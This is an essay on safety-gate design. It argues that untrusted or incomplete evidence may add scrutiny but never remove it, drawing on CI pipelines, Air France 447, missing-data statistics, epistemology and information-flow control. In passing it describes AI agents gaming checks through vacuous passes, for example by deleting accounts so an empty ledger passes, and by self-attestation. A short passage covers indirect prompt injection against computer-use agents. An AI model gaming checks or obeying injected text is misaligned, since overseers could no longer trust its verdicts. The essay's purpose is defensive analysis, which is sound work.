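# Why a safety gate cannot use untrusted evidence to decide its own relevance

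## Gates, evidence and the decision to abstain

A safety gate is a check that must return a verdict before a change or an action can go ahead. On GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, a project can require certain checks to pass before anyone can merge a proposed change into the protected copy of the code, as GitHub's *Status checks* explains. Other gates control releases. Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery* describes a tool that shifts traffic to a new version of a program in steps, measures the new version as it goes, and continues, aborts or pauses depending on the result. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a gate outside software delivery, which accepts or rejects the claims of AI agents doing financial work.

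A gate usually relies on indirect evidence about the thing it protects, such as test results, logs, a scanner's findings, a map of which parts of a program depend on which, and sometimes a written report from the person or AI agent who did the work. Its verdict can be no better than that evidence. Evidence is untrusted if it may be incomplete or wrong, or if the party under review can influence it.

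### How evidence goes wrong

Incomplete evidence often looks the same as evidence that nothing is wrong. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (Zhang, 2026) studies gates that forbid certain dependencies between the parts of a program. Such a gate reads a list of violations. The list may be empty because the program contains no violations, or because the scan left out a file, encountered code it could not model, or ran on an older version of the source. These gaps are not rare. Zhang's reference analysis could not settle 74 of the 240 files in the sample.

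A gap is a known place where the evidence does not settle the facts. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) point out in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* that the usual tools for mapping the calls inside a program issue no warning when they fail to analyze a construct, so a user cannot tell whether the map is incomplete, or where. A gate cannot respond to an omission that nobody reports, so it can abstain sensibly only if its tools list what they could not resolve.

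People can influence a gate's evidence for reasons ranging from fraud to ordinary convenience. On GitHub, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it. A project can prevent this by requiring the result to come from a specific app, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. Some repositories also let the author of a change skip the checks by adding a line to the accompanying message.

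*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls one form of this defect self-attestation. A check can be written as *Q*(*f*(*s*)), where *s* is the thing under review, *f* extracts a value from it and *Q* tests that value. If *s* controls what *f* returns, a bad *s* can pass however strict *Q* is. For example, the paper's own system required every passing verdict to carry a written reason, and it tested for an empty reason by calling a text-trimming method that belonged to the reason object itself. An object with an empty reason could pass by supplying its own version of the method that returned "looks-fine".

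Another of their examples involved no bad faith. Many real platforms refuse a certain kind of installation, but the installer's test ran against a fake platform that accepted every installation, so the test passed for as long as the defect existed.

### Pass, fail and unknown

A gate makes a false pass when it lets through a change that breaks the rule it enforces, and a false block when it rejects a change that keeps the rule. If pass and fail are the only verdicts, a gate that lacks the evidence to decide has to risk one of these mistakes. Abstaining means returning a third verdict, unknown, which avoids a guess and holds the change for further checking.

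Formal verification, which tries to prove programs correct, routinely allows tools to abstain. In SV-COMP, the field's regular competition, a tool answers TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* applies UNKNOWN when a tool cannot decide, crashes, or runs out of time or memory. Similarly, the gate in *FinVerify* accepts a claim only when every required check passes, and rejects it when any required check proves a violation. It abstains if no check proves a violation but a required one cannot finish, or if no check applies to the claim. A learned model that only suspects a violation can make the gate abstain, but never reject the claim.

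It is harder to decide which situations deserve the third verdict. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what business AI agents must do, distinguishes a lookup that succeeds but finds nothing from one that fails, two cases that programmers often merge. When a database of facilities times out, for example, the number of free places is unknown. The method forbids turning either outcome into a default such as zero or false. A successful search that finds nothing counts as a "no" only if the source covers the matter in question.

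Bhardwaj and colleagues instead use ownership to decide whether a gate should fail the work or abstain. Suppose an agent must produce a data file and a gate checks its format. If the agent's file is unreadable, the gate should fail it and let the agent try again. If the unreadable file is the gate's own reference data, which the agent may not touch, another attempt cannot help, and the gate should report that it is unable to judge. The two failures can be identical byte for byte. On this view, a gate has enough evidence to fail work that is empty or broken. Yet twenty-four of Bhardwaj and colleagues' own checkers reported "unable to judge" for broken work. In a measurement with 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work, 84 were excluded as "not judged", and the error rate computed from the rest looked perfect.

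An "unknown" verdict can be abused to hide failures. But the ownership rule assumes that a gate can always evaluate its condition once its own files are in order, and many gates cannot. A scanner may have a complete, well-formed program and still be unable to determine what one call does. In that case nobody is at fault, and "unknown" is the only accurate verdict.

### Two weeks of green builds

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) documents a gate without that verdict. The gate was part of the release pipeline for a system that stores sensor readings and searches them for certain conditions. It ran test cases, each with an expected outcome, and determined whether the release could proceed. In the run Jeon describes, the gate finished in 48 seconds and passed, although it had run 0 of the 2 checks that the detector stays silent when it should and 6 of the 8 consistency checks.

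The cause was a database that nobody had initialised in that environment. The pipeline waited for another database to be ready but had no such step for this one. The step that loads the test data hit the error, downgraded it to a warning and continued. Every case that needed the database then recorded an empty result and was correctly labelled "unavailable".

Two decision rules passed the release even though no cases had produced a result. One counted violations. Let *R* be the set of cases that produced a result and *V* the set of cases in *R* with violations. The rule passed the release if *V* was empty. Since *V* is a subset of *R*, it is always empty when *R* is empty, so the rule passes any release for which the gate examined no cases.

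The other rule applied a logical "and" to the results of the cases that ran, and passed the release unless the outcome equalled False. With no results to combine, the calculation returned a special value meaning "no answer", which does not equal False, so the rule found no inconsistency. Neither rule used *E*. The cases that failed to run were removed from the set before any counting or combining began, and no step compared the number of cases left with the number expected. The pipeline showed as passing for about two weeks.

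The repair was small. The gate now calculates the expected number of cases from the case definitions and compares it with the number that ran, so adding a case raises the expectation automatically. The test "is the outcome False?" became "is the outcome anything other than True?", which also catches "no answer". A third value, "unable to determine", was added to pass and violation. Jeon made it stop the release instead of holding it for a person. That is one way to treat an unknown, but the important change is that an unknown no longer counts as a pass. The next build failed on the same 6 of 8 that had been passing for two weeks. Of eleven new regression tests for the decision rule, six failed when run against the old code.

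The repaired gate checks that the cases run, but not that detectors still detect what they should. The pipeline prints that result to the console but leaves it out of the verdict. Separate work later found a detector that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, apparently because of a rounding artefact, and the build would still have passed if that detector had stopped firing.

This is a single author's account of a system that outsiders cannot inspect, and the author has removed its names and units. Jeon examined only the two rules in the gate that decided the run, and the account can't show how common the failure is. However, readers can check the mechanism without trusting the account, since a count over an empty set is zero and widely used tools document the same behaviour. GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success", even if the check is required, and a job skipped because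 the job before it failed may not block a merge. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* records that the company had also planned to report skipped jobs as successes, but dropped the plan because changes could then get past required checks that had never run. In Argo Rollouts, a query that returns no data passes if the rule is "the result is empty, or at least 95 percent" and fails if the rule is "the result is not empty, and at least 95 percent".

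*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, a 2026 study of a tool that verifies bundles of evidence, defines a vacuous pass as an acceptance in which some intended comparison was absent, bypassed or never really examined. A check that finds no problem is informative only if it could have detected one. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates that could pass vacuously in their own published catalogue, all of which had survived review. One gate checked that an account book's debits equalled its credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty book meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts.

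Counting the checks is a partial defence, and its effectiveness depends on what the count is compared with. *Assay* (2026), a merge gate for code written with AI help, sorts evidence into classes such as ok, weak, stale and missing. It refuses a change if fewer tests ran than earlier evidence reported, unless a human has approved the drop. This rule would catch a test suite that shrinks but would miss one that lacked tests from the start, because the count never drops. Comparing the count with the case definitions, as Jeon does, would reveal the missing tests.

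### What abstaining costs

A false pass is easy to produce, so a designer has to decide how much doubt should make a gate abstain. The scoring in SV-COMP, a software verification competition, implies one threshold. According to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, a correct proof that a program satisfies its specification earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correctly reported violation earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. Any other result, including UNKNOWN, scores zero. If the answer TRUE is right with probability *p*, and we ignore the competition's requirement that a second tool confirm some answers, the expected score is 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* exceeds 16/17, or about 94 percent. The threshold for reporting a violation is the same, and below it abstaining has the higher expected score.

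An UNKNOWN in a competition only means missed points, but in a working team somebody has to deal with it. In Argo Rollouts, an inconclusive result pauses the release at its current step until a person resumes or aborts it. GitHub gives an example in which the delay serves no purpose. A project requires a check named "build" but runs it only when a change touches files in the folder "scripts". When somebody edits a file elsewhere, the check never starts and so never reports, and the change stays blocked with a message that GitHub is waiting for a status. GitHub advises projects not to require workflows that can be skipped in this way.

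These delays add up, especially as AI agents write a growing share of the code. Some gaps are permanent features of a program, so a gate that abstains whenever any gap exists will return "unknown" for every change. Its verdict then doesn't help reviewers tell dangerous changes from harmless ones.

Designers therefore look for ways to reduce the number of cases in which the gate abstains by returning "unknown". The natural tool is a relevance test, a rule that decides whether a particular gap in the evidence matters for the change under review. The aim is reasonable, because most gaps are irrelevant to most changes, and a gate that could reliably tell which ones matter would save a great deal of work without reducing safety.

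### One line in a registry

A small invented example shows the difficulty such a test must handle. The example uses a call graph, which is a map of which functions in a program can call which others. A function is a named block of code that does one job. A scanner builds the graph by reading the code without running it, and draws an arrow between two functions when one calls the other by name. If the program chooses the target only while it is running, the scanner may not be able to tell where the arrow should point, and the call is then unresolved.

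Real programs make many such choices. Rafieian and colleagues compared the maps that three established tools drew of Java programs with records of what the programs did when run, and their system found 1,459 calls that took place but were missing from the maps. In one of these calls, the program looked up the name of a class (a unit of Java code) in a table and loaded that class. The tool missed the call because it could follow only names written as constants.

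Now take a program with 200 functions and 5 unresolved calls. The scanner is better behaved than many real ones and reports all five as gaps. One function, `delete_records`, erases customer data, and the gate has a single rule: block any change that creates a new path from a public request to `delete_records`. At present no such path exists. One of the five unresolved calls is in the function that handles public requests. It has been there for years. It takes a name from the request, looks the name up in a registry file and calls whatever function the registry lists:

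```
# request handler (old code, unchanged)
action = REGISTRY[request.name]
action(request)                      # unresolved call

# registry file
REGISTRY = {
    "export":  export_records,
    "cleanup": delete_records,       # the added line
}
```

The proposed change adds only the "cleanup" line. Its author, who might be a person or a coding agent, means no harm. The author wants a maintenance script to find the function by name, but has forgotten that public requests go through the same registry.

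A public request with the name "cleanup" produced an error before the change and now deletes records. The path that the rule forbids now exists, so the correct verdict is fail. But the scan still shows 200 functions, the same arrows between them and the same five unresolved calls. The new line mentions `delete_records` without calling it, so the scanner draws no new arrow. A gate that passes any change whose scan shows no forbidden path will give this one a false pass.

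A gate that abstains because of the five gaps will hold the change, and a reviewer who opens the request handler has a fair chance of seeing the problem. But the same gaps exist when somebody corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, so the gate will hold that change too. A useful relevance test would release the spelling correction and hold the registry line.

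## The circularity argument, premise by premise

A designer who wants such a test will probably start with the evidence the gate already has. The scan lists the program's functions, the arrows between them and the five unresolved calls, so why not use it to work out which of the five have anything to do with the change? The circularity argument is a reason not to. Write *E* for the evidence that the gate reads. The argument has four premises:

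1. *E* does not settle what happens at the gap.
2. The relevance test reads nothing except *E*.
3. What happens at the gap can affect whether the gap matters for this change.
4. The gate promises no false passes.

The test therefore cannot justify a pass, even though "irrelevant" may be the correct answer. Most gaps are harmless, so a test that always returned "irrelevant" would usually be right. But the gate cannot verify that the test is right about the specific change under review.

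### Two programs with the same scan

The proof needs two possible worlds that produce the same evidence. World A is the registry example, where the added "cleanup" line is harmful. The line is harmless in world B because only the maintenance script reads the registry, and the request handler looks names up in a different table that lists only export functions.

The scanner cannot follow the handler's call in either world, so the two scans are identical. The proposed line is also the same, so the relevance test receives the same input in both worlds and returns the same answer, and the gate reaches the same verdict. Passing the change is a false pass in world A, and holding it delays harmless work in world B. No rule that uses only *E* can hold the change in A and pass it in B.

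A more sophisticated rule has the same problem. A large language model that reads the scan receives the same input in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart. A rule that flips a coin passes the dangerous change as often as the harmless one.

Let *e*(*w*) be the evidence that world *w* produces, and let *h*(*w*) be 1 if the change breaks the gate's rule in that world and 0 otherwise. A gate that never makes a false pass may pass a change on evidence *E* only if *h*(*w*) = 0 in every possible world where *e*(*w*) = *E*. If *h*(*w*) = 1 in even one of those worlds, the gate cannot pass the change, however unlikely that world is. The relevance test cannot remove that world from the set, because the test's answer depends only on *E* and is therefore the same in every world in the set.

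*Axient* (2026), which deals with evidence about financial software on blockchains, makes a closely parallel argument. Suppose every record in a package of evidence is a deterministic function of one generated file, *z*, and nobody has kept an independent observation of the financial state. The package then proves only that the records are consistent with *z*. It cannot distinguish a system whose layers took part in a transaction from one in which somebody generated *z* and derived everything else from it, because every path of evidence runs through *z*. Similarly, a relevance test computed from a scan is another record derived from that scan.

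Protecting the evidence from tampering does not help either. Zhang built a layer that checks whether a scan belongs to the current source code, the current policy and the current list of tolerated violations. It rejected all 54 deliberate mismatches and accepted all 54 valid controls. But as Zhang notes, a dependency graph can match the current source and still be incomplete.

### Why a missing path proves nothing

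The argument is simpler for a gate that relies on a graph. Let *T* be the set of links that really exist in the program and *O* the set that the scanner observed. Suppose every observed link is real, so that *O* ⊆ *T*. Then every path in *O* is also a path in *T*, and anything reachable in *O* is reachable in *T*. But *T* may contain a link that *O* lacks, and one link can be enough to complete a path, so a function that is unreachable in *O* may or may not be reachable in *T*.

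A gate can therefore fail a change when it finds a forbidden path in an incomplete graph, because more links could never make that path disappear. It cannot pass a change because it finds no path. (A map that was certain to contain every real link would have the opposite property, and designers of static analysis tools sometimes build such maps on purpose.)

It is easy to accept the asymmetry for the gate's main rule but forget that it also applies to the relevance test. In the registry example, a natural test starts at the unresolved call in the request handler and follows the arrows to see whether they lead to `delete_records`. The gap is that the scanner drew no arrow from that call, so the search has no arrow to follow and the test returns "irrelevant", as it would for any change to the registry.

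Searching backwards from `delete_records` also fails, because the search would have to cross the same missing arrow. Measuring the distance in the graph between the gap and the changed function fails too, since they may look far apart only because the arrow that would connect them directly is missing. The missing calls that Rafieian and colleagues found were arrows of this kind, present in *T* and absent from *O*.

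### The stall warning on Air France 447

The same structure has appeared in hardware. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep and it loses lift.

The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes the aircraft's stall warning in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold. The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly, so if all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the system treats all three angle readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. This rule was meant partly to prevent spurious warnings.

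The rule is effectively a relevance test. The angle readings are unreliable, and the system uses measured airspeed to decide that it can do without them. This is usually sensible, because an airliner moving at less than 60 knots is almost always on the ground. But ice in the speed probes or a deep stall can also produce a very low reading. A silent warning could therefore mean either that the aircraft was not stalling or that the system had no valid angle with which to tell.

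Ice crystals had probably blocked the speed probes a few minutes before the crash. The autopilot disconnected, and the flying pilot's inputs led to a stall that lasted until impact. From then on, the stall warning stopped whenever all three angle-of-attack readings became invalid and resumed when at least one became valid. Pushing the nose down, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, lowered the angle enough to make a reading valid and set off the warning. On at least two occasions the pilot appears to have responded by pulling the nose up, which raised the angle, lowered the measured speed and silenced the warning. After the stall first silenced the warning, every valid angle reading was at least 35 degrees, well above the low-speed warning threshold of about 10.

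Bad speed readings had probably cut off the warning earlier in a different way. The warning threshold depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. When the iced probes gave abnormally low speeds, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the angle at that moment, and the warning stopped about two seconds too early, even though the angle sensors were working.

The BEA attributed the accident mainly to the icing, inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall, not to the stall warning's logic. It judged that the intermittent warning may have made the situation much harder for the captain to analyse when he returned to the cockpit, but that recovery was doubtless impossible by then. It still recommended that the European regulator require a review of how the warning works when measured speeds are very low.

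### Where the premises fail

The argument is valid, so a designer who wants to pass a change despite a gap has to make one of its four premises false. The designer can do this honestly for any of them.

Sometimes a closer look at the evidence settles what happens at the gap. If the gate has the program's source code and the handler's code shows that it can look up only three fixed names, a better analyser could resolve the call. The right response is then to resolve it and close the gap rather than leave the gap open and label it irrelevant. In a small demonstration, an early version of Zhang's scanner wrongly approved its results in 6 of 120 test cases. The first repair made it stricter, which replaced the six wrong approvals with six needless refusals. Both kinds of error disappeared only when Zhang added explicit rules for finding the file a reference leads to. The repaired scanner then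 handled all 24 cases in a new set correctly on the first run.

A test can also use something besides *E*, such as a record of the calls the program makes when it runs, or the judgement of a reviewer who opens the request handler. This helps only if the extra source would differ between world A and world B. A second scanner with the same blind spot would give the same result in both worlds, and so would a risk score or written summary derived from the first scan, even if the gate's designers list it as a separate input.

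The premise that the gap can matter fails if something trustworthy limits what can happen in the gap. Suppose the team ships the request handler as a separate program that does not contain `delete_records`. The scanner still can't resolve the call, but the call can't target the forbidden function, so the gate can pass the registry line under its rule.

The spelling correction on the help page is a less obvious case of the same thing. The scan doesn't show that the correction is harmless, because it doesn't rule out that one of the five unresolved calls reads a help page and uses a word from it as the name of a function to call. Nobody would take this possibility seriously, but only because they know from outside the scan that the help pages go to a web server that sends them to browsers as text, and that the program never reads them. If the deployment system enforces that separation, the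 gate may rely on it and release the correction. If the separation is only a habit, a future change may break it without any warning in the scan. The gate also has to confirm that the change under review doesn't affect the separation itself.

Some rules can be satisfied despite gaps because they require something to be present. For example, a team might require the program to contain at least one test that calls `delete_records`. Once the scanner finds such a test, the gate can pass even with all five calls unresolved, because no missing link could change that finding. But most safety rules forbid things, and a gate can confirm that something is absent only if the scan covered everything.

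### If a small risk is acceptable

Many gate designers do not promise zero false passes, and they may object that the two-worlds proof sets an absurd standard. Engineers accept small risks all the time, so on this view a relevance test doesn't have to prove anything as long as it is usually right.

The objection is right that evidence can carry information about its own gaps. *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?* (2026) studies systems that answer questions by retrieving linked facts. It proposes a rule that needs no training and uses the structure of the retrieved graph to decide when to abstain. On one benchmark, whose questions require several linked facts, the rule identified a class of cases where the results were highly reliable. Its performance was mixed on other retrieval systems. The researchers conclude that such a rule's reliability depends on what the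 graph represents as well as how it is connected.

So the value of a test of this kind is an empirical matter, and the arithmetic can be disappointing. Suppose a gap matters for the change under review in 2 percent of cases. The test returns "irrelevant" for 95 percent of the harmless gaps, which sounds good, and for 90 percent of the harmful ones, because most of those look harmless in the scan as well. In 10,000 cases the results would be:

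| | Test returns "irrelevant" | Test returns "relevant" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap is harmless | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Gap is harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 9,490 | 510 | 10,000 |

If the test returns "irrelevant", the chance that a gap is harmful is 180 / 9,490, or about 1.9 percent, down from 2 percent before the test. The gate releases 180 of the 200 harmful changes because of a result that lowers the chance of harm by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

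An "irrelevant" result affects the decision only if the team's risk limit lies between about 1.9 and 2 percent. A team that can accept a 2 percent risk can pass all 10,000 changes without building a test, while a team that can accept only 1 percent must hold the changes whatever the test returns.

The important measure is how often the test labels harmful gaps "irrelevant". To bring the risk below one in a thousand while still releasing 95 percent of the harmless gaps, the test could mislabel no more than 9 of the 200 harmful ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this error. The test in the table is right in 93.3 percent of cases, but a test that always returned "irrelevant" would be right in 98 percent while mislabeling every harmful gap.

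Those rates also assume that nobody is trying to beat the test. An author who knows how the test works can exploit a gap that it labels irrelevant. If all 200 harmful cases received that label, the risk after an "irrelevant" result would be 200 / 9,510, or 2.1 percent, slightly higher than before the test.

To measure the 90 and 95 percent figures, a team also has to find out which gaps really mattered in a sample of past changes, and it cannot learn that from the scan. If the team checks the test's answers against the same scan, it will find few errors, because the scan misses the same harmful links both times.

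### Missing data

Statisticians know this difficulty from surveys and medical trials. In his 1976 paper "Inference and Missing Data", Donald Rubin formalised the condition now known as missing at random. Roughly, it requires that the chance of a value being missing does not depend on the value itself, once the observed data are taken into account. If the condition holds, an analyst can use the observed data to estimate what is missing. But if people with high incomes are more likely to leave a survey's income question blank, even among people of the same age and occupation, estimates based on the answers will be too low. An analyst cannot detect this from the answers alone, because the incomes that would reveal it are missing.

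The economist Charles Manski developed a method that does not need the assumption. The analyst fills in the missing values first with the least favourable answers, then with the most favourable, and reports the range between the results. For a yes-or-no question, the width of that range equals the share of answers that are missing. Collecting more data with the same share missing does not narrow the range.

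Zhang's figures show how much the assumption can affect an estimate of the scanner's accuracy. The scanner marked its results as reliable for 212 of 240 files. A separate reference analysis could determine the correct results for only 166 of these, and it agreed with the scanner exactly on all 166, across 713 dependencies. If the other 46 files resemble the 166, the scanner was right about all 212. Without that assumption, it was right about between 166 and 212 of them, or 78 to 100 percent. Zhang does not count the other 46 as correct.

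That caution has some basis. The reference analysis settled 59 of the 60 files from one project, tRPC, but only 13 of the 60 from another, Fastify. The features that make a file hard to settle are more common in some projects than in others, and they might also lead the scanner into errors.

A relevance test that judges an unresolved call by the resolved calls around it assumes something like missing at random. This is a poor assumption for programs. A call is often hard to resolve because the programmer made it flexible, so that one line of code can run many different functions. Unresolved calls are therefore likely to be able to run more functions than resolved ones.

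### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Philosophers have studied a more general form of this circle. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks whether we can justify the belief that our senses are reliable. The simplest argument relies on their track record. We collect a large sample of beliefs based on perception, find that, say, 97 percent were true, and infer that perception is reliable. But checking whether those beliefs were true also requires perception, even if we use cameras, because somebody has to look at the photographs.

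Alston calls this kind of argument epistemically circular, because nobody would accept its premises without already relying in practice on its conclusion, "perception is reliable." It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since the conclusion is not one of the premises. A relevance test can have the same defect. The designer has to treat the graph as complete around the gap to trust the test's output, even though "the gap is irrelevant" need not be one of its inputs.

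*Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Jonathan Vogel's example of a fuel gauge. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it. She sees that it reads "F", believes on that basis that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, though her record would have been just as perfect if the needle had been stuck. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping and thinks it cannot be a way to gain knowledge.

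Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* discusses the case under the label "no-lose epistemology". Roxanne's procedure can support the claim that the gauge is reliable but can never count against it. The path search from the unresolved call is also a no-lose test, because it can never return "relevant".

Stewart Cohen saw a wider problem in such cases, which he called easy knowledge. If a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, we could use what we learned from it to establish its reliability, which seems far too easy. One proposed remedy is a condition called sensitivity, which says that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. The designer of a gate can likewise ask whether the test would still return "irrelevant" if the gap did matter. It does in world A, where the gap matters.

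Alvin Goldman's discussion of perception adds a qualification. If our eyes misled us at random, we would notice the many contradictions, so vision might give us some evidence about its own reliability. But if our eyes misled us systematically, what we saw could be perfectly consistent. The same is true of the evidence a gate uses. Random errors often produce contradictions, which a consistency check may catch. But if a scanner always omits the same kind of call, the resulting graph is consistent and gives no sign that anything is missing.

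Alston argued that epistemically circular arguments can justify their conclusions. If a perceptual belief can be justified simply because it arises from experience in the normal way, then the premises of the track-record argument may be justified before anyone has shown that perception is reliable, and they can then justify its conclusion. The argument cannot persuade somebody who really doubts the senses. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) also proposes modest restrictions on such reasoning rather than a blanket rejection. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* replies to Alston that accepting circular arguments as justification has worse consequences than he thought.

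A gate's designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even the lenient view doesn't support the relevance test. Alston holds that a perceptual belief is justified if it has the right basis in experience and there are "no overriding reasons to the contrary". A reported gap is such a reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who has come to doubt their own colour vision cannot restore confidence in it by reasoning from the colours they see. The gate has more reason for doubt than Roxanne, who merely lacks information about her gauge, because the scanner itself has listed five calls that it could not follow.

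### Does the argument rule out all evidence?

A sceptical reader may suspect that the argument proves too much. If a gate had to establish the soundness of its evidence before using it, no gate could pass anything. The scanner's arrows, for example, depend on the program that parses the source code, which depends in turn on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, and nobody has proved all of these correct.

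Ancient sceptics made a similar argument about knowledge in general, which is now called the problem of the criterion. We need to know which sources are reliable to tell which beliefs are true, but we can't identify the reliable sources without already knowing which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that philosophers still lack a plausible solution. Requiring people to establish the reliability of every source before they use it leads to this circle, but dropping the requirement seems to allow easy knowledge.

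Alston replied that the demand never ends. If a belief needs support from a second belief that its source is reliable, then the two together need a third, and so on. At some point we have to accept that a condition holds without also requiring a justified belief that it confers reliability, so we may as well do so at the start.

A gate can use this answer and keep the circularity argument, which requires only that the evidence leave this particular gap open, not that there be a proof for every source. A team may trust the scanner's resolved arrows by default and still refuse to trust the scanner about a call it listed as unresolved.

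Wittgenstein compared the propositions that we must leave undoubted in order to investigate anything to the hinges on which a door turns. A safety gate also relies on assumptions it does not check. Zhang's gate assumes that the machine running the check is protected and that the agent under review cannot alter the policy or authorise its own exceptions, and Zhang does not try to prove that the parser is correct. Any guarantee of no false passes depends on such assumptions. A team can write them down, and attack or replace them if they look weak. But "this gap is irrelevant" cannot be one of them, because the gate abstained over that question and would have had no reason to abstain if it could assume the answer.

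Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to draw on that same source. Sense perception is probably basic, so a philosopher who doubts the senses may have no alternative to a circular argument. A gate does not need one, because a scanner, like a fuel gauge, is not basic. Roxanne could drain the tank and measure what comes out. An engineer could read the request handler to see which table it uses, and so find out whether the program is the one in world A or the one in world B.

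## Why untrusted evidence may add scrutiny but not remove it

A gate can use untrusted evidence as a reason for more scrutiny, but not for less. Suppose the coding agent that wrote the registry line leaves a note with its change. If the note reads "public requests may reach this entry too, not checked", the gate should hold the change even if nothing else looks wrong. If it reads "only the maintenance script uses this entry", the gate should proceed as though there were no note, because the agent could have written that sentence as easily in world A, where it is false, as in world B, where it is true.

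Both answers follow from a one-way rule: untrusted evidence may move a verdict from pass towards unknown or fail, but never the other way. To state it exactly, rank the verdicts by strictness, so that pass < unknown < fail. Let *g*(*t*) be the verdict that the gate reaches from its trusted evidence *t* alone. Let *s*(*u*) be the verdict that the untrusted evidence *u* calls for, with "pass" if it raises no concern. The gate returns

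*V*(*t*, *u*) = max(*g*(*t*), *s*(*u*)).

The result is never less strict than *g*(*t*). Someone with full control of *u* can delay or block changes, but cannot pass a change that the trusted evidence would have held. Incomplete graphs are a special case, since they can reveal a forbidden path but never rule one out. A cautious designer may also cap *s*(*u*) at "unknown", as *FinVerify* does for its learned model, so that an unverified alarm can cause a change to be examined but not rejected.

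If the trusted evidence leaves a change at "unknown", untrusted evidence cannot release it. If a harmful change looks safe on the trusted evidence, an alarm in the untrusted evidence may still expose the mistake. Designers can welcome such alarms but shouldn't rely on them, because a dishonest author can leave them out.

### What each error costs

When an untrusted alarm is false, someone examines a harmless change, finds nothing and releases it. The team loses some time but learns that the alarm was wrong. When a gate relies on a false assurance, it lets a harmful change through and nobody has a reason to examine it, so the mistake can stay hidden until it does damage. Teams therefore notice far more of their false alarms than their false assurances, and can easily overestimate the relative harm of the alarms.

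Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built a system around this difference. Their agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, where text from strangers appears next to the buttons of trusted programs. An attacker can plant instructions in that text (indirect prompt injection). Wrongly hiding a trusted button may cause the agent to fail at its task, but wrongly showing an attacker's text breaks the safety guarantee. The system therefore hides everything by default and reveals only what a rule identifies as trusted.

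When the stronger of two models wrote the rules, the system hid 56.3 percent of the trusted elements on web pages and showed none of the untrusted free text. An earlier method, which shows everything by default and hides what it judges untrusted, hid only 4.7 percent of the trusted elements but showed 36.7 percent of the untrusted free text. The earlier method might look better if both kinds of error counted equally.

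The comparison holds only when waiting is safe. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a gate that delays the repair for two days also does harm. A team can prepare by deciding in advance who may override the gate and on what grounds. A claim of urgency in the change's own description should not qualify it for the exception.

### Integrity labels and endorsement

Computer security has an older, stricter rule similar to the one-way rule. The Biba model of 1977 gives programs and data integrity levels, which record how far they can be trusted. As Seip and colleagues summarise it, the model bars high-integrity entities from reading low-integrity data. In a variant, a high-integrity program may read the data, but its level then drops to the data's level, and it can no longer write to anything above that level.

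Taken literally, this would stop the gate from reading even the agent's warning, because low-integrity data would then affect a high-integrity verdict. The general property, noninterference, forbids untrusted data from affecting trusted data and secret data from affecting public data. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden point out in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017) that it is too restrictive for most real systems. A password checker, for example, has to act on a stranger's guess and reveal whether it was right.

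Programs therefore need controlled exceptions. Declassification makes secret information public. Endorsement treats information as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced it. An attacker can exploit either one. Suppose a program publishes the product *u* × *s*, where *s* is a secret number and the attacker controls *u*. If *u* is zero, the product reveals nothing, but an attacker who sets *u* to 1 can read the secret.

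*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) rules this out by requiring that an attacker cannot influence what information a system releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who only watches. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) added endorsement and rules that a compiler can check. One rule rejects any endorsement inside a branch whose execution depends on untrusted data.

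That rule catches the mistake in the relevance test. Here are two versions of a gate that must decide whether to set aside the unresolved call in the request handler:

```
scan   : untrusted
review : trusted                  # an engineer has read the request handler

# Version 1
irrelevant = no_path(scan)        # untrusted, because it comes from the scan
if irrelevant:
    gap_ok = endorse(scan.gap)    # rejected: untrusted data chose this branch

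# Version 2
if review.uses_other_table:
    gap_ok = endorse(scan.gap)    # accepted: trusted data chose this branch
```

In the first version, `irrelevant` inherits the label on `scan`, no matter what function connects them. The gate would then use an untrusted value to decide whether to trust something. Myers and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an attacker-controlled variable determines whether the program endorses a second value, which in turn determines whether the program releases a secret. Their rules reject the program.

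The labels record who could have influenced a decision, but they can't show that the decision is right. An engineer who misreads the handler still produces a trusted label, and then a false pass. The labels do provide a short list of places to audit. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this for a small programming language. If a program obeys the paper's typing rules, an attacker who can alter untrusted data at any moment has no more power than one who can act only at the points of declassification and endorsement.

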